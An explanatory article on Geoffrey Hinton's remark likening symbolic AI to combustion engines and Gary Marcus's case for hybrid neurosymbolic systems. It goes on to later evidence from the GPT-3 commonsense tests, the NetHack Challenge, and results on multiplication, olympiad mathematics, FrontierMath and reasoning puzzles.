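# Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of symbolic AI to combustion engines, and Gary Marcus's reply

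## What did Hinton say about combustion engines, and what did he mean?

In the late 2010s, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton reportedly told a gathering of European leaders that spending any more money on symbolic AI would be "a huge mistake". Symbolic AI is the older approach to AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules. Hinton likened funding it to investing in internal combustion engines when electric cars had already arrived. The report comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs both rules and neural networks, and who repeated the remark to contest it.

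Hinton, a British-Canadian emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much to make neural networks work. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Fortune (2026) recounts his joke about the odds that "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" would win the physics prize. The description fits, because his objection to symbols has always been about how minds work as well as how to build machines. Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and wrote *The Algebraic Mind*, a 2001 book on symbols and neural networks. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still call combining the two the most promising path.

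### Rules, networks and hybrids

Symbol manipulation means computing by explicit rules over symbols and variables, as algebra and ordinary software do. Marcus gives a simple example in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the essay for the magazine Nautilus in which he contests Hinton's remark. If a program has the rule x = y + 2 and is given 12 as the value of y, it assigns 12 to y, which computer scientists call variable binding, then adds 2 and gets 14. The rule works for any number, including numbers the program has never been given before.

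Symbolic AI tried to reach intelligence by the same means. Hinton gives an example in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers. A symbolic program is given two facts: Victoria is Charlotte's mother, and James is Charlotte's father. It also has the rule that a child's mother and father are married, since Hinton's imaginary family has no divorces. The program concludes that Victoria is James's wife.

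A neural network contains no such rule. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. To train the network, a programmer shows it examples and adjusts the weights until it gives the right answers. Changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that help is hopelessly slow. Backpropagation, which Hinton helped to establish in the 1980s, sends the errors backwards through the network and computes for all the weights at once whether each should go up or down. Hinton told Ford that this is a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units.

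In the mid-1980s Hinton trained a small network on a family tree. It learned to produce "Victoria" when given "Charlotte" and "mother", though nobody had given it a definition of "mother". The network developed a vector, or set of numerical features, for each person, and the interactions between these vectors produced the answer.

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a neural network with symbol manipulation. For example, a program that totals a photographed receipt might use a network to read the digits and ordinary arithmetic to add them. Nobody objects to this as engineering, but Hinton and Marcus disagree about whether general intelligence requires hybrid systems.

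### The European remark

Marcus has described Hinton's comparison three times, and the versions differ. In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), he wrote that Hinton had called European investment in hybrid models a "huge mistake" and had likened studying hybrids to using obsolete gasoline engines. In Nautilus in March 2022, he wrote that Hinton had been speaking to European Union leaders and had objected more broadly to any further money for "symbol-manipulating approaches". In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an August 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, Marcus dated the engine comparison to about 2018, said it was aimed at "focusing on symbols", and did not mention Europe.

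The new target is broader. Hybrids are one of several uses of symbols, while "symbol-manipulating approaches" covers the whole older tradition, including programs with no neural network. An official who followed the 2020 version of the advice would have turned down the research Marcus wanted, and under the 2022 version would have cut off logic-based AI as well.

The words "huge mistake" are also the only ones Marcus puts in quotation marks; he always paraphrases the engine comparison. In 2020 he mentioned both in one sentence without saying they came from the same speech, so the engine comparison may come from a different conversation that he later conflated with the European one. This is a guess, though Hinton did make a similar comparison to someone else in 2018.

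No recording or transcript of the European talk is known, and Marcus is the only source for it. The timing he gives is plausible, because in 2018 the European Commission was drawing up a plan with the member states that included more investment in AI research, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reported in *Commission gathers leading scientists to discuss latest on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The conference in that headline, held in Brussels on 25 and 26 October, was probably not the occasion, since Hinton is not among the some two dozen speakers listed in its programme, the European Research Council's *Frontier Research and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The programme does list Josef Urban, who spoke on large-scale computer-assisted reasoning, so Europe was then funding work close to the kind that Hinton reportedly wanted it to drop.

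### The petrol engine in Hinton's own words

Ford's interview with Hinton contains a first-hand version of the analogy. Ford conducted his interviews between February and August 2018, had them recorded and transcribed, and gave each person the edited text to revise, so Hinton approved the wording. Ford asked whether the best strategy was to keep investing exclusively in neural networks, or whether Hinton was open to a hybrid approach. Hinton replied that he did not believe hybrids were the answer, and drew an analogy with the car industry.

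Hinton said that petrol engines have merits, such as the amount of energy that fits in a small tank, but also serious faults, and that electric motors have many advantages. He then imagined carmakers who concede that electric motors are making progress and respond with a hybrid in which they "use the electric motor to inject the petrol into the engine". He believed people in conventional AI think the same way. They have to admit that deep learning does amazing things, so they want it as "a kind of low-level servant" that supplies what their symbolic reasoning needs.

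The petrol engine stands for symbolic reasoning and the electric motor for deep learning. Injecting the petrol corresponds to the minor job the hybrid gives the network, like reading the digits on the receipt before the symbolic part does the arithmetic. Hinton objects to putting the symbolic part in charge. He called such designs an attempt by the symbolic camp "to hang on to the view they already have". This is a more specific criticism than the one in Marcus's accounts, where the combustion engine is simply out of date. *The case for hybrid artificial intelligence*, an early second-hand report from TechTalks in March 2020, is closer to the interview, reporting that Hinton compared hybrid AI to a combination of electric motors and combustion engines.

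The analogy is unfair to hybrid cars. In a typical hybrid, the electric motor helps drive the wheels where a petrol engine is weak, when pulling away and in slow traffic, and it recovers energy when the car brakes. The vehicle in Hinton's joke is closer to an ordinary petrol car, which already uses a small electric motor to pump its fuel. Carmakers kept the engine in hybrids largely because of the energy stored in petrol, an advantage Hinton himself acknowledges. A defender of hybrid AI can therefore accept the comparison and ask what in symbolic AI corresponds to that stored energy. Marcus would point to rules that hold for every value of a variable.

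The joke also applies to only one way of combining neural networks and symbolic programs. When a language model calls a calculator or a code interpreter, the network controls the process and uses the symbolic program as a tool. Hinton's objection, as he put it in 2018, does not apply to that arrangement, although the system is a hybrid by Marcus's definition.

### Why Hinton rejected symbols

Hinton's analogy rests on an argument about what happens inside a thinking system. He told Ford that conventional AI is based on "a very naive mistake", the assumption that if symbols go in and symbols come out, there must be symbols all the way between. He holds that there are large vectors of neural activity in between instead.

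Hinton's favourite example is translation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, his slides for a talk on a new Toronto research institute, he called it a perfect problem for symbolic AI because the input and output are both strings of symbols and linguists already know many of the rules. The neural approach, which he labelled "utterly crazy", converts a sentence into a big pattern of activity that belongs to no particular language, then converts that pattern into a sentence in the target language. By 2018 Google's translation service ran on neural networks. Hinton also told AIhub in an interview that translation "should be the preserve of pure symbolic AI".

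This is good evidence against the assumption he was attacking, because it shows that a system can take in and produce symbols without hand-written rules in between. It is weaker evidence that such rules are never useful. Translation also tolerates small errors better than arithmetic does, since one slightly wrong word seldom ruins a sentence but one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

Hinton also appeals to evolution. He told Ford that reasoning came very late and is built on machinery that evolved for something else, so researchers who want to understand the brain should start with perception, motor control and learning instead. This is a reason to study reasoning later, but someone could accept this argument and still expect reasoning to need variables and rules.

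Another objection concerns symbolic AI's view of knowledge as a store of facts plus rules of inference, in which a fact could be copied from one head or machine to another. In a neural network, knowledge is stored in the weights. Hinton pointed out that he cannot give his connection strengths to anyone else, and that they would be useless in a different brain anyway. He can instead give examples, from which the other person learns to respond as he does. If most knowledge is of that kind, a database of hand-written facts holds the wrong kind of thing, however large it is.

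He had put the case more provocatively in 2015, in a talk at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols". Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light needed a medium, the luminiferous aether, because all the waves they understood travelled through one. No such medium exists. Hinton said that pursuing symbolic logic as a component of AI was the same kind of mistake. In the passage Marcus quotes, the physicists were misled by "compelling but incorrect analogies to the only systems they knew". Similarly, logic and computer programs were for a long time the only known systems that could draw conclusions from sentences, so researchers inferred that the mind must work like them.

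Marcus spoke at the same workshop. By his account in Nautilus, Hinton's closing proposal looked like a neural version of a stack, a standard symbolic device that stores items in order and returns the latest one first. When Marcus asked about this during the coffee break, Hinton told him to go away, though only Marcus's side of the exchange is on record. The question was legitimate, because if a network does what a stack does, both the neural and symbolic camps can claim the result.

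In the same year, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio published a review of deep learning in Nature. In its closing lines, as Marcus quotes them, they call for new paradigms to replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". The word "replace" leaves little room for combining the two approaches. Hinton had been more open to that in 1990, when he edited a special issue of the journal Artificial Intelligence, titled *Connectionist Symbol Processing*, that aimed to bridge the two traditions.

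Marcus complained in 2020 that, as far as he knew, Hinton had written nothing lengthy in recent years about why he objects to partly symbolic systems. He has a point about length, since the reasons above come from an interview, a set of slides, a talk and the end of a review article. But they were not secret. Ford's book came out in November 2018 and also includes an interview with Marcus.

Hinton still opens lectures by contrasting the two schools. He did so in a 2025 keynote in Paris on what it means to understand something, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. A listener's account from the University of Bristol Business School (2025) describes another lecture that began with the rival "paradigms of intelligence". His fullest recent statement is in Yascha Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from after the Nobel Prize,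 where he says that the believers in symbols concentrated on slow, deliberate reasoning and neglected intuition.

Hinton's example for Mounk is a choice between saying that all dogs are male and all cats female, and saying the reverse. Both claims are absurd, but he says most men in our culture immediately find the first more natural, without using logic to decide. He explains that each word activates many features, and that for these men the features for "cat" overlap more with those for "woman" than with those for "man".

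Hinton also told Mounk that the logic-based approach "could have worked, but it did not work very well". In 2018 he had called the old notion of AI "just wrong". Although the remark to Mounk is only one sentence in a condensed transcript, it suggests that symbolic AI failed in practice, whereas his earlier view was that it rested on a false premise.

### What he predicted

Several of Hinton's statements are definite enough to compare with later events. All but the last come from the interview with Ford.

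- Hybrid systems are not the answer. Hinton gave no test for this. A fair one would be whether the most capable systems depend on a symbolic part for results that their networks cannot reach alone.
- Neural networks will learn to reason, but it will be "quite a long time" before they do it as well as people. They will be better than people at all sorts of other things first. His example was medical images, which networks would interpret much better than people while remaining a whole lot worse at reasoning about them.
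- Progress will not produce a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Hinton expected communities of systems that divide up the data and tell one another what they have learned.
- A machine that can pass for a person through two hours of wide-ranging conversation, a long form of the Turing test, has "a reasonable amount of probability" of arriving in 10 to 100 years. Counted from 2018, that means between 2028 and 2118. He saw only a very small probability of its coming before the end of the next decade.
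- "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." Hinton said this to MIT Technology Review in November 2020, as Nautilus quotes him, and the quotation has no date attached to it.

The list combines great confidence in neural networks with a slow timetable. If networks learned to reason well within a few years of the interview, without built-in rules, Hinton would have been right about the method but wrong about the schedule.

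## What did Marcus reply, and what did he predict?

Marcus replied to Hinton in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that deep learning suits tasks in which mistakes do little harm, and that making networks bigger will not be enough to make them reliable. He said AI needs symbols as well as deep learning, because symbols supply rules that hold for any case.

The essay opens with Hinton's 2016 advice to "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes how AI now helps radiologists find abnormalities and measure tumours. But demand for radiologists is growing fast, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

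### Cheap and expensive mistakes

Marcus describes deep learning as a way to recognize patterns that works best when rough results are enough. His iPhone once found a rabbit photo he had taken years before, although he had never labelled it. The same software sometimes confuses baby photos of his two children, which is harmless, but a similar mistake in a car can kill someone. Marcus tells of a Tesla in "Full Self Driving Mode" that met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The software didn't recognize the person, who was partly hidden behind the sign, or the sign itself, which was not in its usual place at the roadside, so the human driver had to take over. Marcus calls such cases outliers, meaning they differ a lot from the examples a network learned from.

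His best-known language example comes from GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt describes a thirsty person with a bad cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

The prompt belonged to a batch that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in August 2020. They explain in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them, most at two settings. They graded 71 of the 157 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

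Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander retried six of the failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 and got four right answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 examples and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They noted that retesting only the failures can show improvement but not decline. For example, when asked how many frogs remain on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered five in 2022. In the grape juice example the person now survived, but they rated the answer flawed because it added that the drink would not taste great.

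GPT-3 was clearly unreliable on these prompts. The percentages are weak evidence of its reliability in general, because Davis and Marcus chose the prompts and graded the answers themselves. They also graded strictly, failing one answer only because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork to eat soup.

### Would bigger networks be enough?

OpenAI's main response to such failures was scaling. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's predictions of text improve steadily as it gets more parameters, data and computing power. Marcus objected that a model can keep getting better at predicting words without understanding more. He also objected to the word "laws", because the scaling laws are observations that may stop holding. Similarly, Moore's law, a trend in chip production, lasted for decades and then arguably slowed. Marcus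 thought AI might already be near diminishing returns, and cited two papers.

One came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), Rae and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data. They compared the results of the largest, Gopher (280 billion parameters), with the best results from models of up to 7.1 billion. Gopher did more than 25 per cent better on 79 of 152 tasks, up to 25 per cent better on 57, and no better on 16. The benefit was smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense, and on high-school mathematics Gopher did worse than a smaller model. The researchers thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. DeepMind (2021) made a similar point in its public summary.

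So Marcus was right about what the paper found on reasoning, but he also listed truthfulness among the measures on which scaling had begun to falter. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the Gopher models improved with size, although GPT-3 and several other families had got worse as they grew. The paper also contains evidence of unexpectedly fast progress. In December 2021 Gopher scored 60 per cent on a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where GPT-3 had scored 43.9. That September, forecasters had expected the best score to be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023.

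In the other paper, *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google built chatbots with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and had crowdworkers rate their replies. Marcus's summary, that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy, is too strong. Size alone also improved groundedness, the share of replies making factual claims that a reliable source supports, but it did little for safety.

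The larger gains came from further training on examples that crowdworkers had labelled or corrected, and from letting the model use a search system, a calculator and a translator. These changes raised groundedness to 73.2 per cent. Marcus could therefore say that scaling alone was not enough, but the extra training was ordinary deep learning, and only the outside programs added anything like the symbols he wanted.

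### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's reason for expecting networks to fail on unfamiliar cases goes back to experiments he published in 1998. Marcus gives a simple version in his 2020 paper. A network has to learn from these four examples:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 0010 |
| 1000 | 1000 |
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |

A person soon sees that the output is a copy of the input. The network correctly copies 1110, which is not among the examples, but it turns 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010.

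The network is a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered design with one output unit for each digit. The fault is easiest to see without the middle layer. The last output unit then receives the sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

where x₁ to x₄ are the input digits, w₁ to w₄ are the weights of their connections to this unit, and b is a constant that training also adjusts. A high sum makes the unit give 1 and a low sum makes it give 0. After each example, training changes each weight in proportion to the unit's error multiplied by the input digit on that connection.

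Every number in the training examples ends in 0, so the right answer for the last unit is always 0, and training only pushes its sum down. The last input digit, x₄, is also always 0, so the weight w₄ never changes from its small random starting value. The network therefore learns no connection between the last digit of the input and the last digit of the output. When the network is given 1111, the last unit outputs 0, as it did throughout training.

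The first three output units have learned to copy their digits, but this does not help the fourth, because each unit has its own weights. Marcus reports that adding middle layers, or adding units to them, made no difference.

A symbolic program avoids the problem with the rule f(x) = x. It binds x to 1111 and returns 1111. The rule does not depend on individual digits, so it works even though the program has never handled a number ending in 1. It would also copy the five-digit number 10101.

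Marcus's result concerns one older kind of network, and he notes that success depends heavily on how the problem is set up. A network that used the same weights for all four digits would learn how to copy the last digit from training on the first three. Large language models use a newer design, the transformer, which applies the same weights at every position in a text. They may therefore not have this fault.

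The examples also fit another rule, "copy the first three digits and write 0", which is in effect what the network learned. People prefer f(x) = x because they expect all the digits to work the same way. A learner needs an expectation like this to go beyond its examples, and Marcus wants to use variables and rules to provide it.

### The NetHack Challenge

Marcus's main evidence that symbolic AI still outperformed neural networks at some tasks was the NetHack Challenge, which Facebook researchers and several partners ran in 2021. NetHack is a 1987 game with graphics made of text characters. The player searches for an amulet in a dungeon that changes every game, and has to start again after dying. Entrants could write a program by hand or train a neural network. In the final phase, the organizers ran each entry through 4,096 games and ranked the entries by number of wins, then by median score.

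Marcus wrote that a purely symbolic system had beaten the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1 in the 2021 NetHack Challenge. The organizers, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), reported a similar gap in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, where the best symbolic program's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Symbolic programs also took the top three places. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, reported a more than fourfold gap, possibly because they compared the winner with a purely neural entry.

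RAPH, the team that won the neural prize, had built a hybrid. Hand-written rules decided when its player should eat, explore or fight, and a neural network chose the moves in a fight. This is close to the arrangement Hinton had made fun of, in which an electric motor injects petrol into the engine. RAPH's hybrid lost heavily to programs with no neural network. The contest therefore supports Marcus's claim that symbols are useful, but not his claim that hybrids are better than symbols alone.

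Marcus suspected that symbolic programs won because nobody can memorize a dungeon that changes every game, so a player has to reason about objects and what they can do. The organizers gave more weight to human expertise, because programmers who knew the game could write its strategies straight into their code. The winning program, AutoAscend, had rules to eat fresh, safe corpses until full, otherwise eat rations when hungry, and pray when fainting from hunger. A neural network had to discover such strategies from rare rewards, and it was unclear how best to give it the advice in players' online guides.

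Some of the threefold lead must therefore come from what the programmers knew about NetHack. However, both winning symbolic teams had planned to enter the neural track but switched when their symbolic methods scaled better, according to the organizers' shorter NetHack Challenge report.

Nobody came close to winning the game. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was just above beginner level, while human players who complete the game average about 7 million.

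### Why combine them?

Marcus does not propose a return to symbols alone, which he says did badly at recognizing images and speech. His model is the spell-checker. Programmers used to write rules for common typing errors, until Google found that it could learn corrections from the way millions of users fixed their own mistakes. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", although probably no user had ever typed that, so Marcus thinks a good spell-checker needs both methods. He gives four reasons for building hybrids more generally:

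- Much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and it would be wasteful for a machine to relearn it all from scratch.
- Deep learning alone still has trouble with arithmetic.
- Symbolic programs are better at many other things, such as complex reasoning, searching databases and representing how parts make up a whole. Engineers can also prove that such a program does what it should, as they do for microprocessors.
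- Neural networks are black boxes. People cannot easily tell why a network made a decision or how to correct it, and explicit symbols might help.

One objection to the point about knowledge is that a language model learns from text, which is already symbolic. Marcus answers in his 2020 paper that such a model learns how people use words, not the ideas behind them. The need to do arithmetic and search databases is a good reason to give a network a calculator and a database, but it does not show that a thinking system must have symbols inside it, which is the claim Hinton rejects.

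Marcus answers the engine remark with history. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were severely limited, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade. Marcus agrees with Hinton that AI researchers tried to bury the approach too soon, but says Hinton is "just as wrong" to do the same to symbols by belittling ideas that nobody has fully explored. He also compares the history of AI to a world in which some people shout for iron and others for carbon, and nobody thinks of combining them to make steel.

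This is a better defence of hybrids than of symbolic AI as a whole. By 2022 researchers had spent decades on purely symbolic systems. The largest effort to write down common sense in logical form, Doug Lenat's Cyc, began in 1984 and took thousands of person-years. Marcus himself had called its results disappointing. Researchers had done much less work on hybrids, and he could already name AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as successes.

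### The exchange in Noema

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning answered Marcus in Noema later in 2022. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* lists earlier supposed walls for neural networks. In the 1960s the networks could not handle non-linear functions, a problem backpropagation solved in the 1980s. Later they were hard to train, then short of data and computing power, then dependent on examples that people had labelled by hand. Each problem proved solvable, and Browning and LeCun expected the same of symbolic reasoning.

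They accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but think a network can learn to do so from examples, as children learn long multiplication. They object to a built-in symbolic module partly because it would jump from one discrete symbol to another. That would make it non-differentiable, and backpropagation relies on gradual changes. They also fear the module would become a bottleneck for all the system's reasoning. But they do not want research on hybrids to stop, and they agree with Marcus that scaling alone will not produce human-like intelligence.

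Marcus replied that they had confused how a system develops with how it works. If a network learns to manipulate symbols, it uses both methods, and "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He had never ruled out that symbol manipulation could be learned, though he thought it more likely that people are born with some of the machinery for it. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who heard patterns such as "la ta ta" could recognize them in entirely new syllables.

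He also denied having predicted an end to all progress. He said deep learning on its own is the wrong tool for certain jobs, including reasoning and working out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. The essay supports him, since it praises deep learning for pattern recognition and proposes keeping it as one component, although its title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", suggests the broader claim. On the hurdles, he answered that past success does not guarantee more. Google's Minerva, then the latest system, scored 50 per cent on a difficult high-school mathematics test but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

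Marcus moved somewhat closer to LeCun's position by accepting that symbols could be learned. If a large network learned to bind variables during ordinary training, Marcus could call it a hybrid, and LeCun could say that deep learning had done this alone.

### Forecasts and a scoring rule

Three of Marcus's claims are specific enough to check. In Nautilus he wrote that scaling was perhaps approaching diminishing returns and had begun to falter on measures such as reasoning and truthfulness, but he gave no date. Because the claim is about scaling alone, a fair check has to separate gains from larger networks, more data and more computing power from gains due to new training methods or outside tools.

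The other two predictions come from the 2020 paper. Marcus made a "strong bet" that any robust AI will have some mechanism for binding variables and performing operations on them. By "robust" he means able to apply its knowledge to a wide range of problems as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. His other prediction, the only one of the three with even a vague deadline, was that "within a few years" many people would wonder why researchers had tried for so long to do deep learning largely without symbol manipulation.

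The bet on variable binding is hard to settle, because a network might learn to manipulate symbols without its designers knowing. Marcus therefore proposed that researchers examine any successful neural network to see whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. If they correspond perfectly, neural networks and symbol manipulation both win, and if none of them do, symbol manipulation loses.

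The rule leaves out a partial match, which Marcus thought the most likely result. In an earlier Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he guessed that only some parts of a generally intelligent system would correspond to symbol manipulation. His bet is also easier to confirm than to refute, because one clear example of variable binding inside a robust network would count in his favour, whereas a critic would have to understand the whole network to show that it contained none.

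## How far have neural networks come without built-in symbols?

By late 2026 neural networks had settled well-known open problems in mathematics and could learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. Small networks still multiplied badly unless they wrote out the steps. In 2022 Marcus named arithmetic, reasoning, unfamiliar cases and truthfulness as weaknesses, and progress on them has been uneven. A network that runs a program to get its answer is using symbol manipulation, so it also matters whether the network worked alone.

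### Arithmetic and written steps

GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and it answered questions by predicting one token after another. It made one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token, as other models of this kind do, so a model that answers immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first.

A reasoning model begins as the same kind of network, which its developers then train with reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model writes out many attempts at problems whose answers the developers can check, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to split a problem into parts, note intermediate results and go back when something looks wrong. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024.

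Reasoning models complicate Hinton's picture of symbols at both ends and vectors in between, because they also produce symbols along the way and use them as input for later steps, sometimes for thousands of tokens. But the network computes each step, and nobody has given it rules for doing so.

Writing out the steps makes a large difference to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems, the hardest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one. The models had no tools and at most ten tokens for the answer, which left no room for working. They got between 25 and 61 per cent right. Qwen3.5-2B, a Chinese model with about two billion parameters, got 56.4 per cent right overall but 26.5 per cent when both numbers had three digits.

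Qwen's wrong answers missed by 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. For example, it might give 5,465 instead of 5,445. The model seems to have learned the rough size of a product and something about the parity of its tens digit, but not a procedure that gets every digit right. That fits Marcus's description of deep learning as good for rough results, though the parity pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from Meta's and Google's models.

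In the tests in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), language models without reasoning did excellently at addition, but none scored above 60 per cent on multiplication or division. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, did better by using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A network can therefore do harder arithmetic alone, but it makes more sense to give it a calculator if one is available.

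### Olympiad problems and research mathematics

Written steps have worked much better for proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's.

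FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. The research organization Epoch AI collected its problems from mathematicians, and the hardest can take a specialist several days. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), and by the end of that month GPT-6.1 Sol had a perfect score (LLM Reference, *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

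The networks had outside tools when they earned these scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model run Python code, including a library for symbolic algebra, and requires it to submit its answer as a Python function. GPT-5 Pro could also search the web in one of its runs. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

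The early and late scores also come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public. A score of 97.6 per cent means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55 per cent on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent on those it had, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

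In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The question is how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully rescaled grid does better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

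The rescaled grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs of points at distance one. The tools came from algebraic number theory, and specialists were surprised that they applied to points in a plane.

OpenAI (2026) described the model as general-purpose, with no specific training for mathematics and no program for searching through proof strategies. The company did not say whether the model could run code. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them, Arul Shankar, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*, written by a mathematician for the Mathematical Association of America, is less enthusiastic. It attributes the model's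 success to supposing that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one worked. Plenty of human mathematics is done the same way. Both accounts describe a long argument in which every step has to hold, although Marcus had called deep learning on its own the wrong tool for reasoning.

Such successes are less common on problems chosen in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. The systems had to write their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, so this test also involved a tool.

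### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Mathematics might be a special case, since models can train on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tried to test reasoning with puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* uses four: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. It compares reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The models had to write out every move themselves and could not run code.

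On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy on that puzzle reached zero by about ten discs.

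*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author thanks the AI model Claude Opus for most of the writing, soon disputed the study's design. Some of the river puzzles had no solution. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen, so a model may run out of room to write the answer even if it can solve the puzzle. A long solution is also not necessarily difficult, since the same simple rule produces every move.

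The unsolvable puzzles were a mistake, and the length limit makes the zeros hard to interpret. But the objection about simple rules also helps Marcus. A short program can apply the Hanoi rule thousands of times without error, and he wants symbols for that reliability. A model that can state the rule but can't carry it out a thousand times in a row lacks that reliability, even if most people lack it too.

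Marcus's example of an unfamiliar setting was NetHack, the dungeon game in which hand-written programs beat neural networks in 2021. Language models did poorly at it in early tests, and the best model in BALROG, a game-based benchmark published in late 2024, got about 1.5 per cent of the way through. Models have changed too much since then for that figure to describe current ones.

A more recent test of the same ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the games came out. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software around it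 also preserved its hidden reasoning. It could not run code in either case.

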